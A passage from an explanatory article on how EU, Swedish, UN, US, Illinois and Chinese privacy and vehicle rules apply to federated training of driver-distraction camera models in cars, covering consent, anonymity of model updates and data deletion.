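The answer may also differ between companies. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held, in a case between the EU's data-protection supervisor and its bank-resolution board, that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. A supplier that receives updates without car identifiers could argue that they are anonymous in its hands, even if the carmaker could trace them. But if the supplier can reconstruct a face or single out a driver from an update, removing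 the identifier is not enough to make the update anonymous.

The EU supervisor and the Spanish authority were similarly cautious about updates in their 2025 briefing on federated learning.

### Why anonymity may not be enough

An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a company to get consent before storing or accessing information on a person's own device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for or is done only to transmit a communication. The rule covers any information, personal or not. In its 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles, the EDPB treated a connected car as such a device. In later guidelines, it applied the rule to information that software produces on the device and then sends to a server.

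A model update fits that description closely. Even if a carmaker proved that its updates were anonymous, it might still need the driver's consent to collect them. It could claim an exception to consent by arguing that training is necessary for the warning service, but this looks unlikely to succeed because the service works without training.

The EDPB has not said how these rules apply to federated training in cars. Its chair, Anu Talus, did address cabin cameras in a letter to a member of the European Parliament on 5 May 2025, *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment* (Talus, 2025). Talus explained that full consistency is hard to reach because national rules on in-car cameras differ, and that companies should work out their own role under the GDPR, assess the risks and be open with the people they record. Talus also gave distraction warning as an example of a human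 decision made with a machine's help, so the GDPR's special limits on fully automated decisions do not apply to it. That reasoning is sensible for a chime that the driver can ignore, but it would be less convincing for an insurer that set prices automatically from distraction scores.

According to *Opinion 28/2024*, if a carmaker trains a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the company, temporarily limit use, or order it to erase the data and in some cases the model. If the carmaker has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers the model's later use, even if the training was unlawful. Anonymising the model would not excuse a breach of Article 6(3), which the carmaker must comply with to sell the car.

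### The Swedish reversal

Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, faced a similar question about hospitals when it reviewed a pilot in which two healthcare providers wanted to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. IMY found that the model weights could expose patients, and the pilot ended after the review, according to Valadi and colleagues. IMY later changed its stance, so the original finding is not its settled view.

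An argument that hospitals can safely exchange model updates would need different evidence to apply to cars. A hospital can average its update over thousands of patients before sending it, but a car's update may describe one person, and the carmaker usually knows that person's address.

### Rules outside the EU

The EU's technical rules are spreading faster than its privacy rules. In March 2026 the countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations voted 35 to 0 to adopt a distraction-warning regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). A companion regulation on drowsiness warning went to a vote at the same session. UN vehicle regulations let countries recognise one another's approvals, but the GDPR and Article 6(3) remain EU law. A carmaker could therefore sell much the same warning system in the EU and Japan, run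 federated training only in Japan, and install the improved model in both places. The training would use no images of European drivers, though the model might work less well on their faces.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the closed-loop rule. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that passively detects impaired drivers, and set a deadline of November 2024. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 but has not yet issued a final rule. A camera is one way to meet such a requirement, and the 2021 law does not restrict what carmakers do with the data.

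Under Illinois's biometric privacy act, keeping a face scan on the device can matter a great deal. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over Apple's face and fingerprint unlocking, largely because the biometric data stayed on users' devices and under their control. A carmaker using federated learning would cite that case. Drivers would reply that Apple was not receiving updates computed from users' faces, and that iPhone owners choose to turn the feature on and can delete their data, while a driver may be able to do neither. Texas also requires consent before a company captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, but only its attorney general can sue. State wiretap laws mostly concern conversations, so they matter little for an infrared camera that records no sound, but a carmaker that also trained on speech from a cabin microphone would have to consider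 them.

China's rules come closest to endorsing the idea behind federated learning. The country's provisions on car data, in force since October 2021, encourage companies to process data inside the vehicle unless sending it out is truly necessary, and to leave collection off by default on each drive unless the driver chooses otherwise. Companies may collect biometric data such as faces only to improve driving safety and only when necessary. Training in the car fits the preference for local processing better than uploading images does, though a carmaker would still have to justify sending the model updates.

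The provisions also require a company to delete a driver's sensitive personal information within ten working days of the driver's request, which is hard to do fully under federated learning. A car can erase its stored images in seconds, but once the server has averaged an update into the shared model, the company can't easily remove that driver's contribution.
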